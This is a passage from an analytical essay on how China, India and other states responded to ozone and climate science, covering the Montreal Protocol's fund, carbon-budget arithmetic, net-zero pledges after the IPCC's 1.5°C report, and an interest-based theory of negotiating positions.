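Pfluger quotes a spokesman for China's environment agency as saying that the Chinese would "suffer the most" if the ozone layer broke down, because they were a fifth of humanity. The spokesman added that China would keep making the chemicals anyway because the demand for modernisation was so strong. His first remark hurt his government's case for staying out, so it is fairly good evidence of belief, although his agency was weak. Chinese scientists had also persuaded the government to send observers to UNEP's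 ozone talks as early as 1986.

The Christian Science Monitor's *China, Soviet Union, Japan Drag Feet on Curbs* (1989) reports that China's terms in March 1989 were a fairer formula for poor countries' consumption and an international fund financed by the main CFC producers in rich countries. The fund would support research into substitutes and supply them to poor countries for free.

India worried more about dependence on Western companies. They held the patents on the substitutes, so Indian manufacturers might have to buy from them indefinitely. About two-thirds of Indian users were small or informal businesses, which the government did not know how to find or regulate. Pfluger adds that Indian environmental scientists preferred to spend their limited resources on local pollution, which they could consider more urgent without doubting the chemistry.

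How states valued the damage from ozone loss may also have mattered. The Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Accord Spurs Drive on Global Heating* (1990) asked whether poor nations should spend money to keep fair-skinned Europeans from getting skin cancer. Dark skin gives considerable protection against skin cancer, but none against cataracts or crop damage.

### What the London meeting changed

The dispute reached a crisis in London in June 1990. India said it would not sign unless rich countries accepted its conditions, and Malaysia's delegate accused the United States of "environmental colonialism", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rich-Poor Breach Slows Ozone Accord* (1990). Developing countries estimated that converting their industries would cost $2 billion to $7 billion.

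The parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost of doing without ozone-depleting chemicals. This money would be in addition to existing aid. Rich and poor countries each chose seven members of the committee that ran the fund. If the parties could not reach consensus on the fund, a decision needed a two-thirds vote that included a majority of each group.

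Developing countries kept their ten-year grace period, but they now had to eliminate CFCs by 2010 instead of halving them. In return, the parties acknowledged in the amended treaty that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on the money and technology they received. If a country could not comply because help had not arrived, it could notify the other parties, who would not begin non-compliance proceedings while they considered its case.

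A dispute over technology transfer nearly prevented the agreement. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, told rich countries to sell the technology for making substitutes or change their patent laws. Companies feared that new factories in poor countries would undercut them. Governments settled on a promise to take "every practicable step" to transfer the best substitutes on "fair and most favourable conditions", but India did not get the guarantee it had wanted.

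In the worked example's terms, the fund lowered *c* for its recipients but did not change *p*. Suppose a country has *b* = 2 and abatement costs it 10. If a fund pays 9 of that, the country's threshold falls from 5 to 0.5.

The treaty also gave countries an economic reason to join. Parties had to ban CFC imports from non-members starting in 1990 and CFC exports to them starting in January 1993, and they planned to restrict trade in goods containing CFCs. Pfluger thinks the payments mattered most but that the threat to trade helped, especially for India.

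At the end of the London meeting, the Chinese and Indian delegates promised only to recommend joining. UNEP's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2010) shows that China joined on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992, about six months before the export ban, although Pfluger writes that they signed at the end of the meeting.

The fund started small, at up to $240 million for three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990). An opinion article in The Hindu says India had wanted $1 billion. The Indian environmental organisation Development Alternatives complained in *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement* that India's programme would cost about $1.6 billion and that the fund had approved only some $24 million in four years. Chinese companies did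 better, receiving over $1 billion, more than a third of the total, according to Dialogue Earth. China stopped making CFCs for general use in 2007 and India in 2008, both ahead of the deadline.

### Did developing countries play a role?

Grundmann writes that developing countries "did not play a role" in the ozone treaty and gives this as one reason why agreement on climate is harder. His claim has some merit if he means the 1987 treaty. China and India had still not joined by 1990, when the treaty's members accounted for over 90% of the world's production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba.

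But eight developing countries, including Egypt, Kenya and Mexico, signed on the first day, and Mexico was the first country to ratify. Developing countries had also obtained the grace period, which would have made little sense if nobody needed their consent.

Grundmann's remark is plainly wrong about the treaty in its later form. At 0.3 kilograms per person, China and India could together have used about 585,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, nearly as much as the main Western and Japanese producers had sold in 1983. Pfluger reports a forecast that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could double world CFC production from its 1986 level, even if all four obeyed the original treaty. If that had happened, rich countries' cuts would have achieved little.

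Donors therefore made part of their funding conditional on who joined. In Thatcher's *Speech to Ozone Layer Conference*, Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. According to Hansard (1991), the parties raised the fund to $200 million at the June 1991 meeting that welcomed China's decision to join.

Scientific assessment seems to have influenced donor countries more than recipients. By 1990 scientists had measured ozone losses over the middle latitudes of both hemispheres, where most of the donors are. The United States set four conditions for contributing to the fund, including "conclusive scientific evidence" of the cause and the threat, and a limited and reasonably predictable cost. American officials thought ozone met all four conditions but doubted that climate change would, so they refused to treat the fund as a precedent.

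### Who owns the air's capacity to absorb carbon?

The argument about fairness was already moving to climate. In 1990 the World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, ranked China and India among the five countries contributing most to the build-up of greenhouse gases. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, attacked the ranking in *Global Warming in an Unequal World: A Case of Environmental Colonialism* (1991).

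Agarwal and Narain objected mainly to how the institute had treated natural sinks, the oceans and plants that absorb a large part of what people emit. The institute had in effect credited these sinks to countries in proportion to their emissions. Agarwal and Narain wanted to divide them equally among people.

Suppose the world emits 100 units and sinks absorb 50. A rich country with 20% of the people emits 60 units, and a poor country with 80% emits 40. Under the institute's method, the rich country is responsible for 30 of the remaining 50 units and the poor country for 20. Under Agarwal and Narain's method, the rich country is entitled to only 10 units of absorption, so it is responsible for all 50 remaining units. The poor country is entitled to 40 units, which covers all its emissions, so it is responsible for none. Both methods use the same measurements, and further measurement cannot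 settle which method is right.

Agarwal and Narain also distinguished the "survival" emissions of the poor, such as methane from rice fields, from the "luxury" emissions of people with large cars. This distinction is a problem for governments that use their argument, because a per-person average hides the emissions of rich people in poor countries. Greenpeace India made this point in its 2007 report *Hiding Behind the Poor*.

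Part of the dispute concerned a physical finding, and Indian scientists were largely right about it. The US Environmental Protection Agency had used measurements from other countries to estimate that Indian rice fields released about 38 million tonnes of methane a year. When Indian scientists measured emissions from India's own fields in 1991, their estimate was about 4 million tonnes. After that, an Indian official could distrust foreign estimates without rejecting science.

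### The glaciers and India's own assessments

In November 2009, a month before the Copenhagen climate summit, India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, released a discussion paper on Himalayan glaciers by V. K. Raina, a retired official of the Geological Survey of India. Raina accepted that most of the glaciers were shrinking but thought it was too early to conclude that global warming was making them retreat abnormally. Rajendra Pachauri, the Indian chairman of the IPCC, dismissed the paper as "voodoo science".

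The IPCC's 2007 report on impacts stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 or sooner if warming continued at its current rate. This was physically implausible, because many are hundreds of metres thick. The date came from a report by the campaigning organisation WWF, which relied on a 1999 magazine interview. In January 2010 the IPCC acknowledged the mistake and expressed regret. The claim was in a chapter but not in the Summary for Policymakers, so no delegation had formally endorsed it.

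Ramesh had been right about the date, but this did not confirm Raina's view of the cause. Researchers later used old spy-satellite photographs to show that Himalayan glaciers lost ice about twice as fast after 2000 as in the previous 25 years.

Ramesh said that he respected the IPCC but that India could not depend on it alone. He had announced the Indian Network for Climate Change Assessment in October 2009, before the error became widely known, so the network cannot have been a response to it. The network brought together more than 100 research institutions. Its 2010 assessment covered four regions and four sectors, including farming and health, and projected that India would be roughly 2°C warmer in the 2030s than in the 1970s.

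The network's conclusions were no milder than the IPCC's, which suggests that it was not a device for avoiding them. A national assessment that the Ministry of Earth Sciences published in 2020 was no milder either. It attributed India's warming largely to greenhouse gases and projected about 4.4°C more by the end of the century under very high emissions. The Indian government disputed who wrote assessments and whose measurements they used. The same complaint is part of its case for delaying the IPCC's next reports.

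### China and the word "very"

China released the main findings of its first national climate assessment in December 2006 and published the full report in 2007. The assessment, which involved twelve government bodies, projected that the country would warm by 2.3 to 3.3°C between 2000 and 2050 and warned of serious harm to crops. It also opposed binding emissions limits on the grounds that they would hold back Chinese industry. The government had therefore officially acknowledged a substantial risk while refusing the contribution that other countries wanted.

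China's diplomats still tried to soften the IPCC's wording. In Brussels in April 2007, scientists proposed to express "very high confidence" that climate change was already affecting many natural systems. The IPCC used this phrase to mean at least a nine in ten chance of being correct. China, supported by Saudi Arabia, wanted to delete "very", which would have lowered the stated chance to about eight in ten. Several scientists protested, and the delegates eventually approved the sentence without any statement of confidence.

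Few decisions could depend on the difference between 0.8 and 0.9, so Chinese officials more likely feared how other governments would use a strongly worded sentence, as they did when they tried to move a figure out of the text at Interlaken in 2023. Still, they were contesting a scientific judgement, and the scientists present thought they were wrong.

In January 2010, Xie Zhenhua, China's chief climate negotiator, probably came closer than any other senior Chinese official to doubting the cause of warming. He said that warming was a fact and that the mainstream view was that rich countries' industrial emissions had caused it. But he also mentioned the alternative view that natural cycles were responsible, and said that China should keep an "open attitude". That openness did not become policy. In April 2013, China and the United States issued a joint statement that referred to the "overwhelming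 scientific consensus" on human-caused climate change.

### One principle, two different records

Both governments have relied on common but differentiated responsibilities, the treaty principle that all states share a duty to act but richer and historically larger emitters owe more. It is part of the UN climate convention of 1992. How much it demands of a country depends on how one counts, as approximate figures from the Global Carbon Project, an international research group, show:

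| | Share of world population | Share of fossil CO₂, 2024 | Tonnes of fossil CO₂ per person, 2024 | Share of fossil CO₂ since 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 13% | 14 | 24% |
| European Union | 6% | 6% | 5.5 | 17% |
| China | 17% | 32% | 9 | 15% |
| India | 18% | 8% | 2 | 3–4% |

These figures still support India's case on every measure, but China's case has weakened greatly. China now emits far more per person than the European Union, and its share of past emissions has risen nearly to its share of world population. It can still point out that the United States emits more per person and that many Chinese factories make goods for export.

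The two countries' interests have begun to diverge as a result. In 2016, governments amended the Montreal Protocol to limit hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that do not harm the ozone layer but warm the planet. China agreed to freeze its use of them in 2024, while India secured a schedule that starts in 2028.

### From Copenhagen to net zero

In 2007 the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, promised that India's emissions per person would never exceed those of developed countries. Before the Copenhagen summit, both governments offered to lower their emissions intensity, the amount they emit per unit of economic output. China pledged to cut its intensity by 40 to 45% between 2005 and 2020, and India by 20 to 25%. Such a pledge allows total emissions to grow. If an economy doubles while its intensity falls by 45%, its emissions rise by 10%.

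At the summit, China's delegate insisted on removing a target for rich countries to cut their own emissions by 80% by 2050, according to Mark Lynas, who watched the exchange as an adviser to the Maldives and was on the other side of the dispute. China probably objected because the target, combined with a global goal, would have implied a limit on developing countries' emissions. If rich and poor countries each emitted 50 units and the world agreed to halve the total, an 80% cut by rich countries would leave them with 10 units and poor countries with 40. Developing countries would then have to cut their emissions by a fifth while their economies grew.

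The Paris Agreement avoided this problem by letting each country choose its own pledge. In a joint announcement with the United States in November 2014, China said that its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. The two governments also added the words "in light of different national circumstances" to the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. The Paris text used almost the same phrase, which allowed a country's duties to change as it grew richer.

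In September 2020 Xi Jinping pledged that China would reach carbon neutrality before 2060. In November 2021 Narendra Modi promised that by 2070 India would reach net zero, the state in which removals balance remaining emissions. He also said rich countries should provide $1 trillion in climate finance.

The targets for 2030 and 2035 are more cautious. In its latest NDC, submitted in November 2025, China promised to cut total greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10% from their peak by 2035. This is its first pledge to cut total emissions, but the NDC does not specify the level of the peak, so a higher peak would allow higher emissions in 2035. Analysts at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air had called for a cut of at least 30%. In its 2022 update, India promised that by 2030 it would cut emissions intensity by 45% from the 2005 level and have half its generating capacity from non-fossil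 sources.

Countries still disagree about money. In 2024 rich countries agreed to lead in raising $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035, and India's delegate called the agreement "an optical illusion". The ozone fund started with at most $240 million for three years. In 1990 the Americans correctly predicted that applying the fund's model to climate would cost much more.

### Belief, smog and cheap solar power

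China officially accepted in 2006 that climate change posed a serious risk, but it did not pledge to peak its emissions until 2014 or to reach carbon neutrality until 2020. That delay is too long for belief alone to explain, so something else must also have changed.

Air pollution explains some of the first shift. After severe smog in Beijing in January 2013, the Chinese government announced limits on coal in the most polluted regions, more than a year before it promised a peak in carbon dioxide. But clean air would not have required the pledge for 2060, because filters can clean a power station's smoke without reducing its carbon dioxide, and Chinese air had improved greatly by 2020. Air pollution seems to have had even less influence in India, since the government exempted most coal plants in 2025 from a rule requiring equipment to remove sulphur dioxide.

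Energy security is a reason for China and India to adopt clean energy, but also to keep using coal. China imports over 70% of its crude oil and India nearly 90%, so electric cars and solar power reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers. Both also have plenty of domestic coal. After power shortages in 2021, China approved many new coal plants, and in 2024 it began building about 95 gigawatts of coal power, the most in nearly a decade.

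Falling costs fit the timing best. The prices of solar power and batteries both fell by about 90% between 2010 and the early 2020s. In December 2020, eleven months before Modi's pledge, an Indian auction set a solar price of 1.99 rupees (under 3 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, which most new coal plants could not match. China also makes over 80% of the world's solar panels, so the energy transition increases demand for one of its main exports.

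Both countries then built faster than they had promised. China reached its 2030 target for wind and solar capacity in 2024, and India reached its 50% target for non-fossil capacity in 2025. If fear of warming had been the main influence, governments that found cutting emissions so much easier than expected should have raised their pledges sharply. China instead offered 7 to 10%. (Capacity also flatters India, where coal still generates about 70% of the electricity.)

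Cheap solar power explains the net-zero dates less well. Steel, cement and farming have no equally cheap low-carbon alternative, and a government interested only in low-cost electricity could have stopped at targets for power stations. Before Xi's announcement, researchers at Tsinghua University, led by Xie Zhenhua, had been modelling what limits of 1.5°C and 2°C would require of China. Science therefore probably influenced the choice of a distant goal, though diplomacy may have influenced the timing of the announcement, since Xi spoke while the United States was leaving the Paris Agreement.

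Shared science also indirectly helped lower the cost of solar panels. Chinese manufacturers first grew large by selling to Germany and other European countries, whose governments subsidised solar power partly because they accepted the climate risk. Those subsidies helped make panels cheap enough for China and India to buy in quantity.

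## The 1.5°C report and the spread of net-zero targets

China and India set their net-zero dates during a wave of similar pledges. In October 2018 the IPCC published a special report which found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would mean bringing carbon dioxide emissions to net zero around 2050. *Reframing the climate debate* (Van Coppenolle, Blondeel and Van de Graaf, 2022) reports that 24 countries had adopted or were considering a net-zero target at the end of 2018, and almost 150 three years later. No other climate assessment preceded such a large and fast change in national goals, so this is the best climate case for the influence of shared science.

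### How the island states got their number

Small island states asked for a 1.5°C limit at the 2009 Copenhagen summit because rising seas threatened to make some of them uninhabitable. They failed to get it, and a Sudanese negotiator called the summit's 2°C accord "a suicide pact". According to Carbon Brief's *In depth*, governments made 2°C their formal limit at Cancún in 2010. The islands did obtain a promise to review whether to lower it. The UN published the results in May 2015 and warned that a 2°C limit was not enough to avoid some of the more severe effects of warming.

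In Paris that December, Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, assembled a "high ambition coalition" that came to include the European Union and the United States. Governments kept their 2°C goal and added the aim of "pursuing efforts" towards 1.5°C. Large emitters could accept this fairly easily because the wording did not require any of them to make a particular cut. In return, they got a clause in the accompanying decision that ruled out using the treaty's article on climate losses as a basis for liability or compensation, as the United States had wanted.

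The same decision invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and on the emission paths that would limit warming to that level. Scientists had published little on so low a limit. *Taking science by surprise* (Livingston and Rummukainen, 2020) therefore treats the report as a case of the IPCC organising research as well as reviewing it. Because governments had already chosen 1.5°C, the report could not have persuaded them to do so and could only explain what the commitment involved.

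### What the report found

The IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5°C* estimated that people had already warmed the planet by about 1.0°C and that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. Governments approved the report's summary in Incheon, South Korea, on 6 October 2018.

Some of the projected harms were much greater at 2°C of warming than at 1.5°C. Warm-water coral reefs would decline by 70 to 90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. The Arctic Ocean would lose its summer ice about once a century at 1.5°C and once a decade at 2°C. The share of insect species losing more than half their range would rise from 6% at 1.5°C to 18% at 2°C. Sea level in 2100 would be about 10 centimetres lower at 1.5°C than at 2°C, exposing up to 10 million fewer people to the associated risks.

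Governments and campaigners most often quoted the report's finding about emissions. According to the IPCC's *SR15 headline statements* (2018), carbon dioxide emissions fall to about 45% below their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050 on paths that exceed 1.5°C slightly or not at all. The middle half of the model results ran from 40 to 60% for the 2030 cut and from 2045 to 2055 for the net-zero date. From these numbers, as from the 85% figure for CFCs, a government can see what a chosen result requires.

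### Why a carbon budget implies net zero

Natural sinks absorb about half of the carbon dioxide that people emit, but much of the rest stays in the air for centuries. Straub, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Net Zero Stocktake 2025*, trace the idea of net zero to several papers of 2009. These showed that the eventual warming depends mainly on the total amount of carbon dioxide ever emitted, and that temperatures stay high for centuries after emissions stop. As a rough formula:

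warming from CO₂ ≈ *k* × total CO₂ emitted

The IPCC's current best estimate of *k* is 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. A limit on warming therefore implies a limit on total net emissions, which scientists call a carbon budget. The planet keeps warming as long as people add more carbon dioxide each year than they remove, and stops warming when net emissions reach zero. Any limit, whether 1.5°C or 3°C, therefore requires net zero, and a higher limit only allows a later date. The IPCC's 2022 figures, as reported by pv Europe, put that date in the early 2050s for 1.5°C and the early 2070s for 2°C.

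The net-zero date follows from arithmetic. In 2018 the IPCC estimated that the world could emit another 580 billion tonnes of CO2 and have an even chance of staying within 1.5°C. Annual emissions were about 42 billion tonnes, which would use up this budget in under 14 years. If emissions instead fell in a straight line to zero, the budget would last twice as long, about 28 years, and emissions would reach zero in about 2045. In the IPCC's pathways, emissions reach zero slightly later because they fall faster at the start. For a two-thirds chance, the budget was 420 billion tonnes, and a straight-line decline would reach zero in 2038.

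The budget does not set the same net-zero date for every country, and it covers only carbon dioxide. Methane breaks down in about a decade, so steady methane emissions add little further warming. Straub and colleagues put net zero for all greenhouse gases about two decades after net zero for carbon dioxide.

### Four governments refuse to "welcome" the report

At the UN climate summit in Katowice, Poland, in December 2018, island states and many other governments wanted the decision to "welcome" the report. The United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, all large oil producers, would agree only to "note" it. The US State Department said that welcoming the report would mean endorsing it. Such decisions need consensus, so the proposal failed. The final text thanked the scientists and welcomed the report's "timely completion".

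All four governments belong to the IPCC, which had approved the summary two months earlier. Van Coppenolle and colleagues infer from that approval that every member state agreed with the content. The Katowice dispute suggests this inference is too strong, and American officials had said in October that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings.

Changing a verb would have given other governments a firmer basis for judging pledges against the 2030 and 2050 figures, without changing any finding. The oil producers' objection therefore resembles China's objection to a quotable figure at Interlaken.

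Within three years, three of the four had net-zero targets, for 2050 in the United States and 2060 in Russia and Saudi Arabia. The United States set its target after voters had elected a different president. There is little sign that the Saudi government had changed its mind about the science or its consequences. In the same year, its energy minister said that the International Energy Agency's plan for reaching net zero by 2050 came from "La La Land". Saudi Arabia promotes a "circular carbon economy", in which fossil fuels remain central as long as the carbon is captured or removed, and a distant target was compatible with that policy.

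### Counting the targets

The table combines figures from Van Coppenolle and colleagues, Straub and colleagues, the Energy & Climate Intelligence Unit's *Net Zero Scorecard* (2025), and Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026).

| Date | Countries with a target, including proposals | Share of world emissions | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | 22 | – | Sweden has a law |
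| End of 2018 | 24 | – | – |
| December 2019 | 73 (members of one alliance) | – | – |
| December 2020 | 127 | 63% | – |
| End of 2021 | almost 150 | 89% (CO₂ only) | – |
| May 2022 | 146 | – | 35 in law |
| September 2025 | 137 | at least 74% | 32 in law, or 47 counting EU members |
| November 2026 | 137 | at least 76% | 73% in law or formal policy |

These counts overstate the early spread of net-zero targets. In September 2019, 66 governments joined a new Climate Ambition Alliance at a UN summit, and for years the Net Zero Tracker used membership of that alliance as its main basis for listing a country's target as "proposed". Much of the 2019 jump therefore came from governments signing a joint declaration. Of the 146 countries counted in May 2022, 66 had only proposed a target or mentioned one in a declaration.

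Net Zero Tracker finds that new target-setting has stalled across the governments and companies it follows. The share of emissions covered by net-zero targets fell by 13 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, mainly because the United States abandoned its target. But the proportion of remaining targets in law or formal policy rose from 52% in 2024 to 67% in 2025 and 73% in 2026, although the Tracker had also begun to reclassify alliance members that had since sent climate plans to the UN.

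### Governments that acted before the report

New Zealand, Norway and Costa Rica pledged carbon neutrality in 2007. The Maldives did so in 2009, Ethiopia in 2013, the Marshall Islands in 2015 and Portugal in 2016. Many of these early pledges relied heavily on offsets, in which a country pays for emissions cuts elsewhere and counts them as its own. Sweden went further in 2017 with a law requiring net zero by 2045, five years before the IPCC's central date. In September 2017, 19 countries formed a coalition committed to carbon neutrality.

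A government could therefore set a target without the 2018 report. An earlier assessment may have helped. In 2014 the IPCC emphasized the carbon budget in its fifth assessment and concluded that staying below 2°C would require "near zero emissions" of long-lived greenhouse gases by the end of the century.

That conclusion also had capable advocates. Farhana Yamin, a lawyer and experienced climate negotiator, began promoting a net-zero goal in 2013. She helped set up an informal network, mostly of women, who called themselves the Lionesses. It included Christiana Figueres, who ran the UN climate secretariat, and Laurence Tubiana, France's chief envoy for the Paris talks. The network was close to what Haas meant by an epistemic community.

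Yamin thought net zero was easier to explain than half a degree of warming. It also removed the argument over base years and reduced the dispute about fairness to when each country should reach zero. This probably helped the idea spread, and it allowed countries to set different dates, such as China's 2060 and India's 2070. Negotiators kept the words "net zero" out of the Paris Agreement, but on the last day they agreed to aim for "a balance" between emissions and removals in the second half of the century.

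### A date, a treaty, protests or imitation

Van Coppenolle and colleagues call the 2018 report a tipping point. They interpret the history through a theory of how international norms spread and leave the causes of individual pledges to later research. Evidence that the report led to pledges therefore has to come from how particular governments used it.

Britain is the clearest example. A week after the IPCC published the report, ministers asked their statutory advisers, the Committee on Climate Change, to reconsider the country's target of an 80% cut in emissions. The committee recommended net zero by 2050, and in June 2019 Britain became the first G7 country to legislate for it. This closely resembles the British decision on CFCs. But ministers had said in April 2018 that they would seek this advice once the report was out, so they were already inclined to act.

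New Zealand's 2019 law copied the report even more directly. It required methane from farming and waste to fall by 24 to 47% by 2050, a range taken from the IPCC's 1.5°C pathways for agriculture. No voter or foreign government would have asked for those numbers. But New Zealand had first pledged carbon neutrality in 2007, so the report mainly changed the form of its goal.

The Paris text explains why so many governments chose a balance of emissions and removals over some other kind of target, but not why so many chose 2050, since a balance in 2095 would also have satisfied it. The 1.5°C report strengthened the case for 2050, but negotiators had already included net zero by that date among the options in a 2014 draft text, and a group of business leaders had campaigned for it in 2015.

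Protesters made net-zero pledges more rewarding for politicians. Greta Thunberg began her school strike in Stockholm in August 2018, two months before the report appeared, and millions of people joined strikes in 2019. This explanation partly overlaps with the first, because the protesters used the report as their main evidence. When members of the US Congress asked Thunberg to testify, she submitted the report as her testimony. Protests may explain some of the European decisions of 2019, but they don't explain the pledges by Russia or Saudi Arabia well.

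Governments also imitated one another. In mid-2019, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them to bring plans for net zero by 2050 to his September summit, where the 66 joined the alliance. Japan and South Korea made their pledges within weeks of China's in 2020. Australia, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Russia and India followed around the Glasgow summit of late 2021. If the evidence alone had persuaded governments, their decisions should have been spread more evenly over the three years after the report.

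The quality of the targets supports this explanation. In *The net zero wave*, Green, Hale and Arceo (2024) find that countries that adopted targets early tended to have more robust ones from the start, and suggest that later adopters may be acting more symbolically. In Brazil, for example, President Jair Bolsonaro announced a 2050 target in 2021 but made it conditional on foreign money and adopted no binding policy to reach it, according to Straub and colleagues. His government also weakened the country's near-term pledge.

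The most telling evidence is how governments responded to the two halves of the IPCC's finding. The cut of about 45% by 2030 and the net-zero date of 2050 appeared in the same sentence, with the same authority. Well over a hundred governments adopted or proposed a net-zero date, but their pledges for 2030 fell far short of the required cut. The two halves differed in when the costs would fall. In the worked example's terms, a pledge for 2050 makes *c* close to zero for the ministers who announce it, so even a government with a very low *p* can sign.

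The report therefore had the most influence where officials had a procedure for turning its figures into law, as in Britain and New Zealand. Most other governments took the idea of net zero from the Paris text, chose a date with help from the report, and used summits as the occasion to set their targets, so the number of targets is weak evidence that governments came to see the risk as more serious.

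### What the targets are worth

Long-term targets would reduce warming more than near-term pledges if governments meet them. UNEP's 2026 figures, as Mail & Guardian reports them, put warming at 2.1°C if governments meet both their net-zero targets and their near-term pledges, half a degree lower than with the pledges alone. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives similar figures: 2.7°C under current policies, 2.6°C if governments meet their targets for 2030 and 2035, and 2.1°C if they also meet their binding long-term targets. UNEP uses some of the Tracker's data, so the two series are not fully independent. In both, near-term targets reduce warming by only 0.1 or 0.2°C, and the larger reduction from long-term targets depends on future governments.

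Experts doubt that states will achieve much of what they have pledged in their net-zero targets. In 2023 Joeri Rogelj and colleagues, writing in *Science*, rated 35 national net-zero targets by whether they were legally binding, whether a credible plan supported them, and whether existing policies would lower emissions over the next decade. They had low confidence in about nine out of ten of the targets. Those of the European Union, Britain and New Zealand were among the few that rated well.

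Those three had also used the science directly in setting their goals, which may be part of the reason. But they were also rich and already inclined towards climate policy. Nor has a high rating guaranteed that a policy lasts. In 2025 New Zealand's government decided to weaken its methane target to a cut of 14 to 24%. Climate Action Tracker now lists it with the United States and Canada among countries reversing their climate policies at a "staggering" level.

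Some long-term targets have led to stronger near-term ones. After EU leaders endorsed climate neutrality by 2050, they raised their 2030 target from a 40% cut in emissions to a 55% cut, relative to 1990. In Germany, the constitutional court ruled in 2021 that the climate law left too much of the emissions reduction until after 2030. The judges relied partly on a national carbon budget that government advisers had derived from IPCC figures. Within months, Germany moved its net-zero date from 2050 to 2045 and raised its 2030 target from 55% to 65%. Van Coppenolle and colleagues argue that even a government that makes a pledge only for show can be held to it. The German case shows how this can happen, although it requires a government that obeys its courts.

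World emissions show no comparable change. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that they grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. This slowdown began before the report and before most of the targets.

### Where the 1.5°C limit stands in 2026

UNEP now calls exceeding 1.5°C "imminent and unavoidable". Climate Action Tracker expects long-term warming to pass that level around 2030, at the early end of the range the IPCC gave in 2018. It calculates that keeping the excess as small as possible would require global emissions cuts of about 4% a year until 2030, 7% a year in the early 2030s and 9% a year after that.

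Net zero would stop the warming but not reverse it. Returning to 1.5°C would also require large-scale carbon removal, which UNEP is unsure is possible. Researchers disagree about how to present this. Climate Analytics (2026) complained in September that a UNEP report on the subject neglected ways of cutting emissions and risked becoming "a call to apathy". Hilda Heine, the president of the Marshall Islands, said at the Antalya summit in November that the response to passing 1.5°C "must be overwhelming or the world we know is over" (Daily Sabah, *Report warns world headed for ‘irrecoverable’ climate overshoot*).

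At recent rates of about 40 billion tonnes a year, the world will have used about 360 billion tonnes of the IPCC's 580-billion-tonne carbon budget by the end of 2026. UNEP estimates that every five more years at this rate adds about 0.1°C to peak warming.

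## Do vulnerability and cost predict states' positions?

Britain put a 2050 net-zero date into law after the IPCC's 1.5°C report, while Saudi Arabia would not agree to welcome the report. *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994), by the political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta, offers one explanation for such differences that starts from states' interests rather than their views of the science. In their theory, a state's position in environmental negotiations depends mainly on how much it stands to lose from environmental damage and how much reducing that damage would cost it. If they are right, assessments affected who supported controls only by changing one of these two quantities.

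### Four kinds of country

| | Low ecological vulnerability | High ecological vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low abatement cost | Bystander | Pusher |
| High abatement cost | Dragger | Intermediate |

Pushers are states that demand strict rules because they are vulnerable to environmental damage and can cut emissions cheaply. Draggers resist strict rules because they are less vulnerable and would find cuts costly. Bystanders could cut emissions cheaply but have little reason to, while intermediates want protection but find it expensive. The theory places bystanders and intermediates between pushers and draggers in their support for strict rules.

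In the worked example's terms, vulnerability is part of *b* and abatement cost is *c*. The theory classifies countries relative to one another, but a government deciding whether to act compares its own *b* with its own *c*. Suppose the average country has *b* = 20 and *c* = 5. A country with *b* = 100 and *c* = 10 is above average on both, so it is an intermediate in the table. A country with *b* = 24 and *c* = 4 is a pusher. Yet the intermediate would save ten times what it spends and the pusher only six times, so the intermediate has more reason to want controls.

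### The ozone and acid-rain tests

For ozone, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta measured vulnerability by skin cancer rates and expressed costs as a share of national income. They admitted that skin cancer has other causes, but they had too few countries to separate these statistically, and they found no mid-1970s rates for Austria or the Netherlands. They also counted only what governments knew in the early 1980s. Their measure therefore leaves out the greater ozone loss near the poles, which they say became evident only after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol. (UNEP's papers of 1986 had already forecast it.)

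Their other case was acid rain in Europe. Sulphur dioxide from power stations can travel hundreds of kilometres before it falls as acid on forests and lakes. In the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, governments agreed to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta measured vulnerability with maps of critical loads, the largest amounts of acid that ecosystems can absorb without harm. They took costs from an Austrian research institute's model of sulphur controls. They left out very small countries and emitters, as well as Canada, the United States and Turkey, which the European monitoring network covered poorly or not at all. They used vulnerability data from 1991, six years after the agreement, arguing that earlier cuts had not improved the ecosystems much.

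Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, report that countries' positions on ozone largely matched the predictions. On acid rain, the theory explained only the pushers well. Countries in the other three groups mostly behaved alike, doing little about sulphur. Sprinz (1992), in *The Impact of International and Domestic Factors*, had described the same study's results more favourably, saying that it found substantial support for the theory in both cases.

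In Sprinz's own statistical test on acid rain, a country's support for controls depended more on their cost and on its access to technology than on its exposure to pollution from abroad, which suggests that vulnerability is the weaker of the theory's two predictors. He also cites a study of the North Sea by Sunneva Sætevik, who found that countries receiving more pollution than they sent out wanted stricter rules, and that this balance predicted positions better than vulnerability did.

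A state's costs also depend on the terms being negotiated. Britain objected to measuring the 30% sulphur cut from 1980, because its emissions had already fallen by then and it could easily have met a target measured from the early 1970s. Its environment department was still willing to sign, but Thatcher overruled it, although both faced the same national costs and damage.

### West Germany and the United States

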